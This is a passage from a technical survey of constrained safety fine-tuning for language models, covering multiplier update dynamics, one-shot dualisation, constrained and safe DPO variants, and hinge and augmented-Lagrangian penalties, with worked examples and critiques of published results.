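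Their analysis also explains why momentum, which usually helps to train a network, harms the multiplier's updates. Ordinary momentum with coefficient m and step size s is the same as νPI with a proportional gain of −sm/(1 − m)². Because this gain is negative, λ grows faster while the violation is shrinking. In their test on a small classification problem with known multipliers, momentum and the Adam optimiser both left λ oscillating, while νPI converged. A developer who updates λ with the network's optimiser may cause this oscillation without noticing.

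νPI was unstable at ν = 0 on a classifier with fairness constraints. At ν = 0.99, it reached a training accuracy of 92.4%, compared with 89% for the ordinary update, and both ended with a constraint violation of about 1.7%.

### Resets and caps

A satisfied constraint needs no weight, so a shortcut that Sohrabi and colleagues attribute to Gallego-Posada and others resets λ to zero whenever the cost is below the threshold. This removes the 340 updates of unwinding in the first example. Sohrabi and colleagues compared it with νPI on an image classifier that could keep at most 30% of each layer:

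| Multiplier update | Distance from the limit across layers, in percentage points | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.8 to 5.2 below | 84.1% |
| With resets | 0 to 1.2 above | 85.3% |
| νPI | 1.7 below to 0.1 above | 86.2% |

Network size can be measured exactly, but a mean cost estimated from sampled responses is noisy. At the solution the true cost usually equals the threshold, so about half of all batches fall below it by chance. If λ is reset to zero each time this happens, it will be reset about every second batch, long before it can reach its correct value.

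Noise is less of a problem for a cap on λ. In the first example, a cap of 3 reduces the time λ takes to return to 1.5 from 340 updates to 60. However, a cap below the correct multiplier leaves the constraint permanently violated. A developer can use a known safe policy to estimate roughly how high the cap must be. If the policy's expected cost is s below the threshold, and its reward after the KL penalty is at most g below the best possible without the constraint, the correct multiplier is at most g/s. With g = 2 and s = 0.5, a cap of 4 is high enough. This bound applies to optimisation over all possible policies, not just those a network can represent, so a developer training a network should set the cap somewhat higher.

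Dividing the combined advantage by 1 + λ also keeps the weights bounded, but λ can still grow. Raising λ from 9 to 99 increases the weight on the cost only from 0.90 to 0.99, yet λ then takes many more updates to come back down. Stooke and colleagues suggested controlling the cost weight, λ/(1 + λ), directly and left this for later work.

### The average policy and the last one

Oscillation matters even where theory guarantees convergence, because many guarantees for primal-dual updates apply only to the average of the policies visited during training. To use that average, a developer would keep every checkpoint and pick one at random to answer each prompt. Suppose half the checkpoints give harmful responses to 20% of prompts, and the other half give none but refuse far too often. The average policy meets a 10% limit on harmful responses, but each checkpoint is either too harmful or too cautious.

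Developers deploy one network, normally the last checkpoint. As Li and colleagues point out, a guarantee about the average over checkpoints implies little about that network. Averaging the checkpoints' weights doesn't solve the problem, because a network's output probabilities are not linear in its weights.

The last policy can even move away from the solution. Li and colleagues consider a game whose payoff is the product of the two players' choices, so it has no curvature to damp the oscillation. If both players take steps of 0.1 at the same time, their distance from the solution grows by about 0.5% per step, which makes it about twelve times as large after 500 steps.

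Sohrabi and colleagues recommend alternating the updates to λ and the policy, so that the policy step uses the newest λ. This keeps the swings in such a game from growing without limit, and it adds no computation because the algorithm still measures the violation only once. If the algorithm steps the policy first and then updates λ from the batch it sampled before that step, the updates are in effect simultaneous.

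In another example by Li and colleagues, the policy chooses between two responses, the first with a reward of 1 and the second with a reward of 0. The constraint allows the first at most 30% of the time, which is exactly how often the reference model already chooses it. The solution is therefore to leave the reference model unchanged, but the ordinary method failed to converge with β = 0.05 and steps of 0.6. Near the solution, simultaneous updates increase the error by about 2% per step, whereas alternating updates would reduce it by about 1.5%.

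### Optimistic updates

Li and colleagues stop the oscillation with optimistic updates, which extrapolate from the last two measurements. If the violation was 0.10 and is now 0.06, the update uses 2 × 0.06 − 0.10 = 0.02 instead of 0.06. They prove that the last policy and the last multiplier approach the solution, with an error that shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. The proof assumes the Slater condition, bounded rewards, and a reference model that gives every response at least some minimum probability.

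This result covers policies whose probabilities the algorithm can set directly. For neural network policies, Li and colleagues prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the solution. The size of that neighbourhood depends on the error in each policy step and on the minimum probability of a response, which is very small when responses are several hundred tokens long.

Sohrabi and colleagues show that the extrapolated update for λ is equivalent to proportional-integral control with K_P equal to K_I. Setting the gains equal fixes the damping, often at a low level. In the spring model, η = 1 and a policy step size of 0.1 correspond to K_I = 0.1. A K_P of 0.1 raises the damping ratio only from 0.1 to 0.15, far less than a separately chosen K_P of 1.8 would.

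### Evidence from robots and from text

Most experiments on damping use simulated robots. In the Safety Gym tasks, a robot earns reward for reaching goals and incurs a cost for touching hazards. Stooke and colleagues found that a four-legged robot's cost oscillated under the ordinary update, and that setting K_P = 1 damped the oscillation at all four cost limits they tried. On four tasks, adding a proportional term reduced the total constraint violation during training for every K_I below 0.1. A large K_I alone also steadied the cost, but λ then jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward.

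Violations during training matter for a robot that can break something while it learns. In fine-tuning, the final checkpoint matters more, because harmful samples usually reach nobody as long as the model cannot act outside its training environment. *Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a different method, reports no significant difference between PID control and the ordinary update on its tasks, even after considerable tuning. With a simulated car, both earned the same reward. The mean cost per episode was 13.7 with PID control and 16.7 without it, but the 99th percentile was 83 with it and 64 without it.

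In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) studied how much the choice of λ matters. They trained robots with 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10, ten times each, and plotted the final reward and cost against λ. The best fixed value in such a λ-profile is the one at which the cost curve crosses the cost limit. This value differed between tasks, and results varied widely between runs with the same λ. On one task, the value chosen for a cost limit of 25 gave a mean cost of only 4.75.

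With a limit of 25, the ordinary adaptive update matched the best fixed weight on two navigation tasks and beat it on two others. Spoor and colleagues attribute this to training taking a different path when λ changes. Han found that the final multiplier did worse when used as a fixed weight, which is consistent with this explanation.

Spoor and colleagues also found that PID control did not consistently beat the ordinary update across eight tasks. They used a single setting, with the proportional and integral gains (K_P and K_I) both at 0.0001 and no derivative term, and they acknowledge this as a limitation. Stooke and colleagues used proportional gains of 0.25 and 1. The comparison therefore tests optimistic updates with very small steps more than it tests strong damping.

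Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter language model with the public reward and cost models of Dai and colleagues, using PPO for the policy and the extrapolated update for ln λ. The optimistic version met the safety constraint and kept a competitive reward, while the ordinary version became less safe by the end of training. However, Li and colleagues deliberately chose step sizes large enough to make the ordinary version unstable, and they scored the results with the same models used in training. The experiment shows that damping can stabilise an unstable run, but not that a run with a well-chosen step size needs it. It also leaves open whether a derivative term helps on text, or whether a larger K_P widens the range of workable step sizes as it did for robots.

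Spoor and colleagues' results may carry over only partly to shorter runs. They trained for about 1,750 rounds of data collection, whereas Han's run lasted 80 steps and λ overshot only once. In runs this short, damping matters mainly because it affects how close the last checkpoint is to the threshold.

### Reading a training log

A developer can see most of these faults by plotting λ, the unsmoothed mean cost and the reward on the same time axis. In a regular oscillation, λ lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle, so λ peaks as the cost falls through the threshold.

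The plot also gives a starting value for K_P. If each peak in the cost's distance above the threshold is r times the one before, the damping ratio ζ is about −ln(r) / 2π. For a swing that lasts T updates, the spring model reaches a ratio of 1 at

K_P ≈ K_I × T × (1 − ζ) / π

If the integral gain K_I is 0.1 and the multiplier oscillates with a period of 63 updates, each peak 53% as large as the one before, then the damping ratio ζ is 0.1 and the proportional gain K_P comes to 1.8. Noise may require a lower K_P.

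| Pattern in the log | Likely fault | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and λ swing regularly, with λ a quarter-cycle behind | Too little damping | Raise K_P, or lower K_I and accept slower progress |
| The swings grow | Negative damping from momentum, simultaneous updates or a Lagrangian that curves the wrong way | Remove momentum, alternate the updates, raise K_P |
| Cost stays far below the threshold while λ falls slowly and reward suffers | λ built up during a long violation | Cap λ or raise K_P |
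| λ jumps from batch to batch while the average cost is steady | The proportional or derivative term amplifies noise | Raise ν, use larger batches or lower K_P and K_D |
| λ alternates between zero and very high values, and reward stalls | K_I is too large | Lower K_I |
| λ repeatedly drops to zero in one step, and cost settles above the threshold | Noise triggers resets | Turn resets off |
| λ stays at its cap, and cost stays above the threshold | The cap is too low, or no policy can meet the threshold | Check that the threshold is attainable, then raise the cap |
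| λ is still climbing when the run ends, and cost is falling slowly towards the threshold | K_I is too small, or K_P is too large | Raise K_I, start λ higher or lower K_P |

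## Solving for the multiplier directly

The multiplier λ oscillates because it is learned at the same time as the policy. If the objective includes a KL penalty, a developer can instead compute λ before training, using scored responses from the reference model. The developer then has to train the policy only once, with λ as a fixed weight on the cost.

### The best policy for a given multiplier

When λ is fixed, the problem is ordinary RLHF with r − λC as the reward. Its solution has an exact formula:

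π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp((r(x, y) − λC(x, y)) / β) / Z_λ(x)

Here Z_λ(x) is the sum of the numerators over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one response's net reward r − λC exceeds another's by β, its odds against the other are e (about 2.7) times what they are under the reference model.

The formula comes from rewriting the objective. For any policy π, on a single prompt,

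E[r − λC] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z_λ(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_λ)

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π = π_λ. The best policy is therefore π_λ, which achieves the value β log Z_λ(x).

Take a prompt with three possible responses, β = 1 and a threshold of d = 0.2:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Cost | Policy at λ = 0 | Policy at λ = 1.50 |
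|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Cautious answer | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Full but harmful answer | 0.2 | 2 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.20 |

At λ = 0 the numerators are 0.5, 0.3e ≈ 0.82 and 0.2e² ≈ 1.48. The harmful answer has 53% of the probability, above the 20% that the threshold allows. Its probability falls to 20% when its numerator is a quarter of the other two combined, or about 0.33. Solving 0.2 exp(2 − λ) = 0.33 gives λ ≈ 1.50.

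The refusal and the cautious answer have the same cost, so λ does not change the ratio of their probabilities. The constraint moves probability from the harmful answer to the other two in that ratio.

### The dual function

Averaging β log Z_λ(x) over prompts and adding λd gives the dual function:

D(λ) = β E_x[log E_ref[exp((r − λC) / β)]] + λd

The inner average, E_ref, runs over responses from the reference model, so a developer can estimate D without training anything. Chittepu and colleagues derive its slope and curvature:

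D′(λ) = d − E[C], with responses drawn from π_λ

D″(λ) = (variance of C under π_λ, averaged over prompts) / β

Since a variance is never negative, D is convex, and raising λ never raises the expected cost. Bisection can therefore find the λ at which the slope of D is zero. If the slope is already zero or positive at λ = 0, the solution is λ = 0.

| λ | Expected cost | Slope | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
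| 0 | 0.53 | −0.33 | 1.027 |
| 1 | 0.29 | −0.09 | 0.820 |
| 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.798 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.816 |

A bisection between 0 and 2 tries λ = 1 and then λ = 1.5, which is within 0.003 of the answer.

At the solution, the policy has an expected reward of 0.896 and a KL divergence of 0.098, so the constrained objective is 0.798, the same as the minimum of D. The difference between these two values, called the duality gap, is zero whenever the Slater condition holds and the developer can choose among all possible distributions over responses.

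The multiplier is also unique if the cost varies between responses to the same prompt. With several constraints, uniqueness also requires that the costs not duplicate one another. If two cost models give almost the same scores, D is nearly flat in one direction, and the data barely determine how to divide the weight between them.

### One-shot dualisation

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, turned this calculation into a training method. They require the new policy's mean cost to be lower than the reference model's by a margin b, which sets d to the reference model's mean cost minus b. Adding a constant to every cost then changes nothing, so a cost model trained only on comparisons is good enough. The method has four steps:

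1. The reference model writes many responses to each prompt in a sample, and a reward model and a cost model score them.
2. A search over λ finds the minimum of D, as estimated from these scores.
3. For pairs of responses, the algorithm draws artificial preferences from the Bradley-Terry formula, with r − λC as the score.
4. The policy trains on these pairs by direct preference optimisation.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, is a 2023 method that avoids reinforcement learning by running the exact formula backwards. If π is the best policy for some reward, that reward equals β log(π / π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. For a preferred response y₊ and a rejected one y₋, the Bradley-Terry loss becomes

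−log σ(β log[π(y₊ | x) / π_ref(y₊ | x)] − β log[π(y₋ | x) / π_ref(y₋ | x)])

Training on this loss uses a fixed set of pairs, so the policy does not have to generate anything while it learns.

Huang and colleagues started from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B and scored responses with public reward and cost models from Dai and colleagues. They estimated D from 1,000 prompts with 128 responses each, at β = 0.1. They then trained eight models with different values of λ and checked how well D had predicted the fall in mean cost on test prompts. Five of the eight are shown here:

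| λ | Predicted fall in mean cost | Measured fall (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 (a rise) | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions were within the measured interval, and in the other two cases the model's cost fell slightly more than predicted. This is good evidence that the calculation also holds for a trained network at this scale, but it is not evidence about actual harm, because the same cost model supplied the training signal and measured the fall.

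As a separate check, GPT-4-turbo compared each model's responses with those of the starting model. At any given level of helpfulness, the one-shot models were safer than the other models compared, including one that Dai and colleagues had trained with a multiplier and PPO.

Each model took about 15 hours to train on one GPU. Huang and colleagues estimate that Dai and colleagues' method would take 40 to 60 hours on a faster GPU, but they extrapolated this from a different constrained method because Dai and colleagues did not report a training time. Being able to reuse the scored responses is a clearer advantage. Changing the threshold or β requires only a new search over λ, so a developer can plot the predicted trade-off before training any model.

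A second version replaces the reward and cost models with two language models trained with DPO, one on helpfulness comparisons and the other on safety comparisons. It uses their log-probability ratios to the reference model as scores. GPT-4-turbo rated this version slightly lower, which Huang and colleagues attribute to inaccuracies in those ratios.

LARA, the inference-time method of Chittepu and colleagues, computes λ in the same way but leaves the language model unchanged. For example, it can sample several responses to each prompt and return the one with the highest r − λC.

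### When the optimum is far from the reference model

The calculation uses only responses that the reference model writes, so it becomes unreliable when the best policy depends on responses that the reference model rarely gives. Suppose only one in 50 of the reference model's responses to some hostile prompts is safe. A sample of 16 responses then has a 72% chance of containing no safe response, and a sample of 128 has an 8% chance. If a prompt's sample has no safe response, raising λ can do little to lower the estimated cost on that prompt. The search then raises λ further to cut the cost on other prompts, which makes the policy more cautious than necessary.

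Huang and colleagues found this error in their own data. With fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, the estimated λ was too high, especially for strict limits. The number of prompts mattered less, and about 600 were enough for a stable estimate.

A small β makes the problem worse. At β = 0.1, raising a response's net reward by 1 multiplies its weight by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so one or two samples can dominate the estimate for a prompt. Reweighting K samples also cannot represent a KL divergence above log K, which is 4.9 for 128 samples, even if the true optimum has a much larger divergence.

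Chittepu and colleagues prove that the error in λ shrinks as the numbers of prompts and responses grow, provided D has enough curvature. Their bound contains the factor exp(4(R + Λc) / β), where R and c are the largest possible sizes of the reward and the cost, and Λ is the top of the search range. If R, c and Λ all equal 1, this factor is about 3,000 at β = 1 and above 10³⁴ at β = 0.1. This is a worst-case bound, and the predictions of Huang and colleagues were far more accurate than it guarantees. At their settings, however, the bound is too loose to offer practical assurance.

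To protect against an unlucky choice of prompts, Chittepu and colleagues suggest recomputing λ on many resampled sets of prompts and using one of the higher values. This cannot help when safe responses are missing from the sample, in which case λ is already too high.

Distance from the reference model also magnifies errors in the scores. Let ε be the typical (root-mean-square) error in the cost difference between two responses from the reference model. Huang and colleagues show that the true expected cost can exceed the threshold by at most

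(√(1/2) + √(M/2)) ε, where M = E_ref[(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))²]

If the policy still matches the reference model, M is 1 and the bound is 1.4ε. If the policy gives half its probability to a response with probability 0.001 under the reference model, M is about 250 and the bound is about 12ε. In the earlier example, a rare fourth response wrongly scored as safe could cause this kind of error.

### Networks of limited capacity

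The duality gap is zero only if the developer can choose any distribution over responses. A network can represent only some distributions, and a single network usually cannot reproduce a random mixture of two networks of its size, so the gap is no longer zero.

Suppose a very small network can represent only two policies in the three-response example, the ones for λ = 0 and λ = 2. The first has an expected cost of 0.53 and the second 0.13, so only the second is feasible, and its objective is 0.68. The first policy maximises the Lagrangian when λ is below about 0.88 and the second when λ is above it, so no λ gives an expected cost of 0.2. The minimum of the dual function is now 0.74, which leaves a gap of 0.06 between it and the best feasible objective. Using the first policy for a random 17% of requests and the second for the rest would meet the threshold and close the gap, but the network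 cannot represent that mixture.

A large language model can represent far more policies, so its gap should be much smaller. However, the one-shot calculation of λ assumes the policy can be any distribution, so its λ may be slightly wrong for the network. In *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore apply dual ascent to the network itself. They train the policy to maximise the Lagrangian for the current λ before each update of λ, whereas the online multiplier loop takes only a small policy step between updates. Zhang and colleagues bound the gap between the best constrained value over all distributions and the minimum of the network's dual function. They also bound how far a policy trained with a nearly optimal λ can fall short on the objective and the constraints. Together, these bounds show that the method finds the best constrained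 policy up to an error that depends on the network's capacity.

The iterative method, like the main one-shot method, needs a reward model and a cost model as well as the policy. Zhang and colleagues tested it on PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset from Dai and colleagues' project, and on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The iterative method is more accurate but requires more training, because the policy has to adapt to every new λ. A reasonable compromise is to start from the one-shot λ, measure the trained model's cost, and continue only if it misses the threshold.

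### Constrained DPO

Liu, Sun and Zheng proposed constrained DPO in 2024, an earlier iterative method that also needs a reward model and a cost model. For the current λ, it relabels pairs of responses according to r − λC and trains the policy on them with DPO. It then measures the policy's expected cost and changes λ in proportion to the difference between that cost and the threshold.

Huang and colleagues object that this method requires another round of training for each update of λ, although the reference model's scored responses would give the same slope for much less compute. They add that the update lacks the projection that keeps λ from going below zero, so it may not solve the original problem.

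Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, avoid training a reward model or a cost model. Their difficulty is that the available data compare responses on helpfulness and on harm separately, while DPO needs comparisons on r − λC. They solve it in stages:

1. A first model, π_r, trains with ordinary DPO on the helpfulness comparisons.
2. A second model, π, trains on the harm comparisons, using a loss that depends on π_r and the current λ.
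3. Annotators label new responses from π as safe or unsafe, and the algorithm estimates the expected cost from their labels.
4. The multiplier rises or falls with this estimate, within fixed limits, and the second model trains again.

The loss in the second step comes from solving the exact formula for the cost:

C(x, y) = (β/λ) log[π_r(y | x) / π(y | x)] + a term that depends only on x

The original reference model has cancelled out, so the second stage is ordinary DPO on the harm comparisons, with the safer response preferred, π_r as the reference model and β/λ as the KL coefficient. In the three-response example, the first stage produces the policy for λ = 0. The second stage multiplies the harmful answer's probability by exp(−1.50) ≈ 0.22, then rescales all three probabilities to sum to 1. This reduces the harmful answer's probability from 0.53 to 0.20.

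The third step is hard to carry out. If a share p of annotators call a response unsafe, the method estimates its cost as log(p / (1 − p)), which is infinite when they all agree. Each response therefore needs many labels. Du and colleagues avoid collecting so many labels by testing two other versions. One fixes λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4, which makes it a weighted sum with no threshold. The other starts from the model trained at λ = 2 and adjusts λ using an open cost model, with less than an hour of extra training.

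Du and colleagues also started from Alpaca-7B, and evaluated the results with a reward model and a cost model from Dai and colleagues. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, both versions beat all the methods they were compared with. On the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, both did worse than the final model of Dai and colleagues. Training that model does not fit on a single 96-gigabyte GPU, which was enough for the fixed-λ version.

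The convergence guarantee depends on how well the comparisons cover the responses that the optimal and intermediate policies produce. A further version removes this condition by seeking out unfamiliar responses and collecting new comparisons on them, but its error bound grows with the number of possible prompts and responses, which is enormous for text. Both guarantees apply to a policy picked at random from all the rounds, not to the policy from the last round.

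All these methods share a limitation of the exact formula, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examine in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. The best policy shifts the reference model's log-odds between two responses by their difference in net reward divided by β. If the reference model gives the safe response a probability of 1% and the harmful one 99%, the safe response's log-odds are −4.6. At β = 0.1, an advantage of 0.3 in net reward adds 3 to the log-odds, which raises the safe response's probability to only 17%. The mean cost over all prompts can still be within the threshold.

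Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF pursue different objectives in such cases. That conclusion seems too strong, because the algebra behind DPO holds whichever response the reference model favours, and they acknowledge that the RLHF optimum also favours the worse response. As a remedy, they add constraints that make the policy favour the preferred response in each pair.

### Excluding unsafe responses altogether

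Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, return to the strict requirement that every response be safe. They set the reward of an unsafe response to minus infinity, so the exact formula gives it a probability of zero. In the three-response example, the refusal gets 0.38 and the cautious answer 0.62. Allowing no harmful answers, instead of 20%, lowers the objective from 0.80 to 0.27.

SafeDPO needs no reward model, cost model or multiplier. It uses pairs of responses in which annotators have marked the more helpful response and labelled each one safe or unsafe:

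1. If the more helpful response is safe, the pair stays as it is.
2. If the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, the algorithm swaps them, so that the safe one counts as preferred.
3. If both are unsafe, the algorithm discards the pair.
4. The policy trains on the remaining pairs with DPO, with an extra margin Δ for pairs that contain one safe and one unsafe response.

The margin makes the policy separate safe from unsafe responses faster. Without it, the DPO gradient on a pair has a factor of σ(0) = 0.5 at the start of training. With a margin of Δ = 5, this factor starts at σ(5) ≈ 0.99 and stays above 0.5 until the policy has separated the two responses by Δ. Kim and colleagues prove that the margin does not change the optimal policy.

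The proof assumes that the reference model gives safe responses at least some minimum probability on every prompt. A trained network still gives unsafe responses a small probability, so it only approaches the optimum. The method also ignores how harmful an unsafe response is. Discarding pairs in which both responses are unsafe probably removes many of the prompts on which the reference model is most dangerous.

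Kim and colleagues trained on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and tested models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. They measured safety with a cost model and a separate score from 0 to 10, and report that SafeDPO gave much safer responses and competitive helpfulness. Other groups rank SafeDPO lower. In tests by Du and colleagues, it did worse than their own method on both sets of prompts.

Chittepu and colleagues compared several methods on a 3-billion-parameter model with 1,024 test prompts. When reward and cost models judged the responses, the method of Dai and colleagues gave the best balance of helpfulness and safety. SafeDPO was about as safe as picking the best of several samples with λ = 0.6, but less helpful. GPT-4o-mini rated SafeDPO and best-of-several sampling about equally, and its ratings of the sampled responses hardly changed with λ. Its helpfulness and harmlessness scores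 had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models, so it may have been rating overall quality on both scales, which would make it poorly suited to measuring a trade-off between them.

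## Using penalties, augmented Lagrangians and barriers on language models

Methods with a single multiplier learn the weight on the constraint during training and apply it to every prompt. Some researchers avoid having to find the right weight during training by fixing a penalty coefficient in advance. Others use a separate multiplier for each example or prompt.

### A fixed hinge penalty

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* replaces the multiplier with a hinge penalty that has a constant coefficient ρ:

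maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) − ρ max(0, E[C(x, y)] − d)

A training step runs as follows:

1. The policy responds to a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score the responses.
2. The algorithm averages the cost scores and subtracts d.
3. If the result is positive, PPO takes a step on the reward and the cost, with weight ρ on the cost. Otherwise it takes a step on the reward alone.

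The printed loss gives the cost term the wrong sign, so minimising it would raise the cost. This is presumably a misprint.

The earlier example with three possible responses shows why a hinge can work. The threshold allows the harmful answer 20% of the time, and the correct multiplier is 1.50. With ρ = 1, the best policy gives the harmful answer 29% of the time. With any ρ above 1.50, it does so exactly 20% of the time, whether ρ is 2 or 20. In practice, the developer does not know the multiplier that ρ has to exceed.

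Training can't hold the policy exactly at the threshold where the hinge penalty starts, so the penalty switches on and off. A penalty with a coefficient of 20 has to be active in about 7.5% of updates to supply an average weight of 1.5. Noise in the batch mean also makes it switch.

The researchers chose ρ = 20 after trying several values. At ρ = 30, every response scored as safe, but many lost much of their reward. An exact hinge should give the same policy at 20 and 30 if both exceed the multiplier, so this sensitivity to ρ suggests that the penalty was rarely zero.

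The listed thresholds, −0.4 and −0.5, may explain why. The cost model returns a probability between 0 and 1, so if the thresholds are taken literally, every batch violates them and the method reduces to a fixed weight of 20 on the cost. The list may instead follow the sign convention of Dai and colleagues, in which case the thresholds are 0.4 and 0.5.

### What the certificate covers

The word "certifiable" refers to a theorem. If rewards never exceed R_max in size and ρ is at least R_max/ε, the policy that maximises the penalised objective earns at least as much reward as the best feasible policy, and its violation is at most ε.

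This holds because a violation above ε would incur a penalty above R_max, making the total negative, while a feasible policy incurs no penalty, so its total is at least zero if rewards are never negative. If rewards can be as low as −R_max, ρ has to be at least 2R_max/ε.

The training settings list a clipping range of 50 for scores. With R_max = 50 and ρ = 20, the theorem limits the violation to 2.5, which is uninformative because the cost cannot exceed 1. Limiting the violation to 0.05 would require a ρ of at least 1,000. The researchers acknowledge that they use a moderate ρ and no information about R_max.

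The theorem also leaves out the KL penalty. It describes a single policy, whereas many guarantees for multipliers describe an average over checkpoints. But it assumes that training finds the best possible policy, which PPO does not guarantee, so training may never reach the policy the theorem describes.

Even a tight bound would apply only to the average score from a learned cost model. Human experts checked 1,000 responses from the finished policy. The cost model passed 898 of them, and the experts judged 56 of those (6.2%) unsafe. The cost model could therefore pass every response from a policy that is still unsafe about 6% of the time, or more often if training exploits the cost model's errors. Even if the scores are accurate probabilities, a threshold of 0.4 on their mean allows 40% of responses to be unsafe.

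A stronger guarantee holds when the same penalty is used to select among finished responses. The model generates ten candidates for a prompt, and the algorithm returns the one with the highest r − ρ max(0, C − d). If at least one candidate is within the threshold and ρ is large enough, the returned response's cost exceeds d by at most ε. The guarantee applies to each response separately, but only to its cost as scored by the cost model. Discarding every candidate above d would do better, because it allows no excess and needs no coefficient. On 80 prompts, an expert judged 76 of the selected responses safe, compared with 49 for the model of Dai and colleagues.

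### The comparison with a learned multiplier

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also changes the cost model, to a classifier trained on 2,500 responses with safe or unsafe labels. To separate the two changes, the researchers trained a policy with each combination of cost model and objective. They tested all four on the 200 prompts of JailbreakBench, a public set of requests for harmful help, and people judged the responses:

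| Cost model | Objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Learned multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Dai and colleagues | Fixed hinge | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| New classifier | Learned multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| New classifier | Fixed hinge | 91.5% | 85.5% |

WildGuard, a safety classifier from another group, ranked the four policies in the same order. Both changes appear to help, and the hinge helps more when the policy is trained with the new classifier.

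This result is weaker evidence for the hinge than it looks, because the researchers do not report retuning the multiplier for the classifier. The classifier's scores lie between 0 and 1, a much narrower range than the older cost model's, so a multiplier with its old settings would penalise them far less than a fixed coefficient of 20 does. The researchers also report no run with an ordinary fixed weight of 20, which would show whether the hinge matters at all. On 1,172 prompts, human judges gave the full method win rates of 54% for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness over the model of Dai and colleagues.

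The case against the older cost model is also partly flawed. The researchers argue that ranking can push a safe response's cost above zero when another safe response is even safer, because the number of comparisons grows faster than the number of labels. In their example, five responses give ten comparisons but only five labels, and a safe response ends up with a cost of +0.1. But the loss used by Dai and colleagues includes a label term for both responses in every comparison, so the label terms grow just as fast. With one label term per comparison, the cost of the response in the example settles at −0.45, which is still safe.

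In another test, the older cost model rejected 422 of 466 safe responses, although Dai and colleagues had found that their cost models matched 85% to 96% of safety labels. The two groups may have interpreted the scores differently.

Removing the multiplier saves almost no compute, since its update changes one number. The method still needs a cost model and a critic for the cost, and one full training cycle took about 240 GPU-hours.

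### A hinge on each response

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* moves the hinge inside the average. With a fixed coefficient, the penalised objective is

maximise E[r(x, y) − ρ max(0, C(x, y))] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The principle behind RePO is to optimise helpfulness only where the response is already safe. A safe response counts only for its reward, which rules out safety compensation. In the published experiments, RePO improved safety more than the methods it was compared with, without reducing helpfulness.

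The change is easy to implement because the new objective is an ordinary average of a modified score, and nothing switches on or off for a whole batch.

But the hinge is no longer exact. In the three-response example with β = 1, ρ has to be about 4.7 to cut the probability of the harmful answer to 1%, and about 7.0 to cut it to 0.1%. Each further tenfold reduction requires increasing ρ by β ln 10, or about 2.3, and no finite ρ brings the probability to zero. For the same reason, a learned multiplier on this constraint would keep growing unless the threshold allows a little harm.

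The hinge penalty is also zero for both a response with a cost of −0.01 and one with a cost of −5. If the cost model is unreliable near zero, the developer can use max(0, C + m) so that the penalty starts at a cost of −m, where m is a safety margin.

### One multiplier per example

RePO still applies the same coefficient to every prompt. Hounie and colleagues instead give each training example its own multiplier, λ_i, and combine it with a quadratic penalty in an augmented Lagrangian. Their method is supervised fine-tuning on a fixed dataset, without a learned reward. They use a learned cost model only for evaluation.

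In the safety task, which limits the probability of a standard refusal on each prompt, the violation v_i is the amount by which the refusal's average log-probability per token misses its limit. The model computes this number exactly during the normal training pass. For each batch, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. It computes v_i for every example in the batch.
2. It updates those examples' multipliers with λ_i ← λ_i + η max(v_i, −λ_i/ρ).
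3. It takes a gradient step on the model, in which the constraint on example i has weight max(0, λ_i + ρv_i).

If η equals ρ, the second step is the classical augmented Lagrangian update. Hounie and colleagues use a much smaller η, because they take only one gradient step on the model before the next update.

**Relaxation.** In the relaxed version, the threshold on example i rises by u_i, at a price of τu_i² in the loss. The algorithm never has to store u_i, because a formula gives its best value. Writing s_i = v_i + λ_i/ρ for the shifted violation, the best relaxation is

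u_i = ρs_i / (ρ + 2τ) when s_i is positive, and 0 otherwise

Substituting this value turns the penalty coefficient ρ into 2ρτ/(ρ + 2τ), which is always less than 2τ. The relaxation also makes each multiplier decay slightly at every update, so an example whose constraint cannot be met can no longer dominate training. At the solution, u_i equals λ_i/(2τ), so the constraints that are hardest to satisfy are relaxed the most.

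**Results.** Hounie and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 12,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 ordinary instructions. They measured refusals on new harmful prompts, and helpfulness by how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of the starting model:

| Method | Refusals of harmful prompts | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0% | 50.0% |
| Limit on the average, strictest setting | 100% | 41.2% |
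| Limit on the average, looser setting | 70.0% | 44.2% |
| Limit on each example | 99.8% | 45.0% |
| Relaxed limits, τ = 20 | 73.0% | 46.8% |
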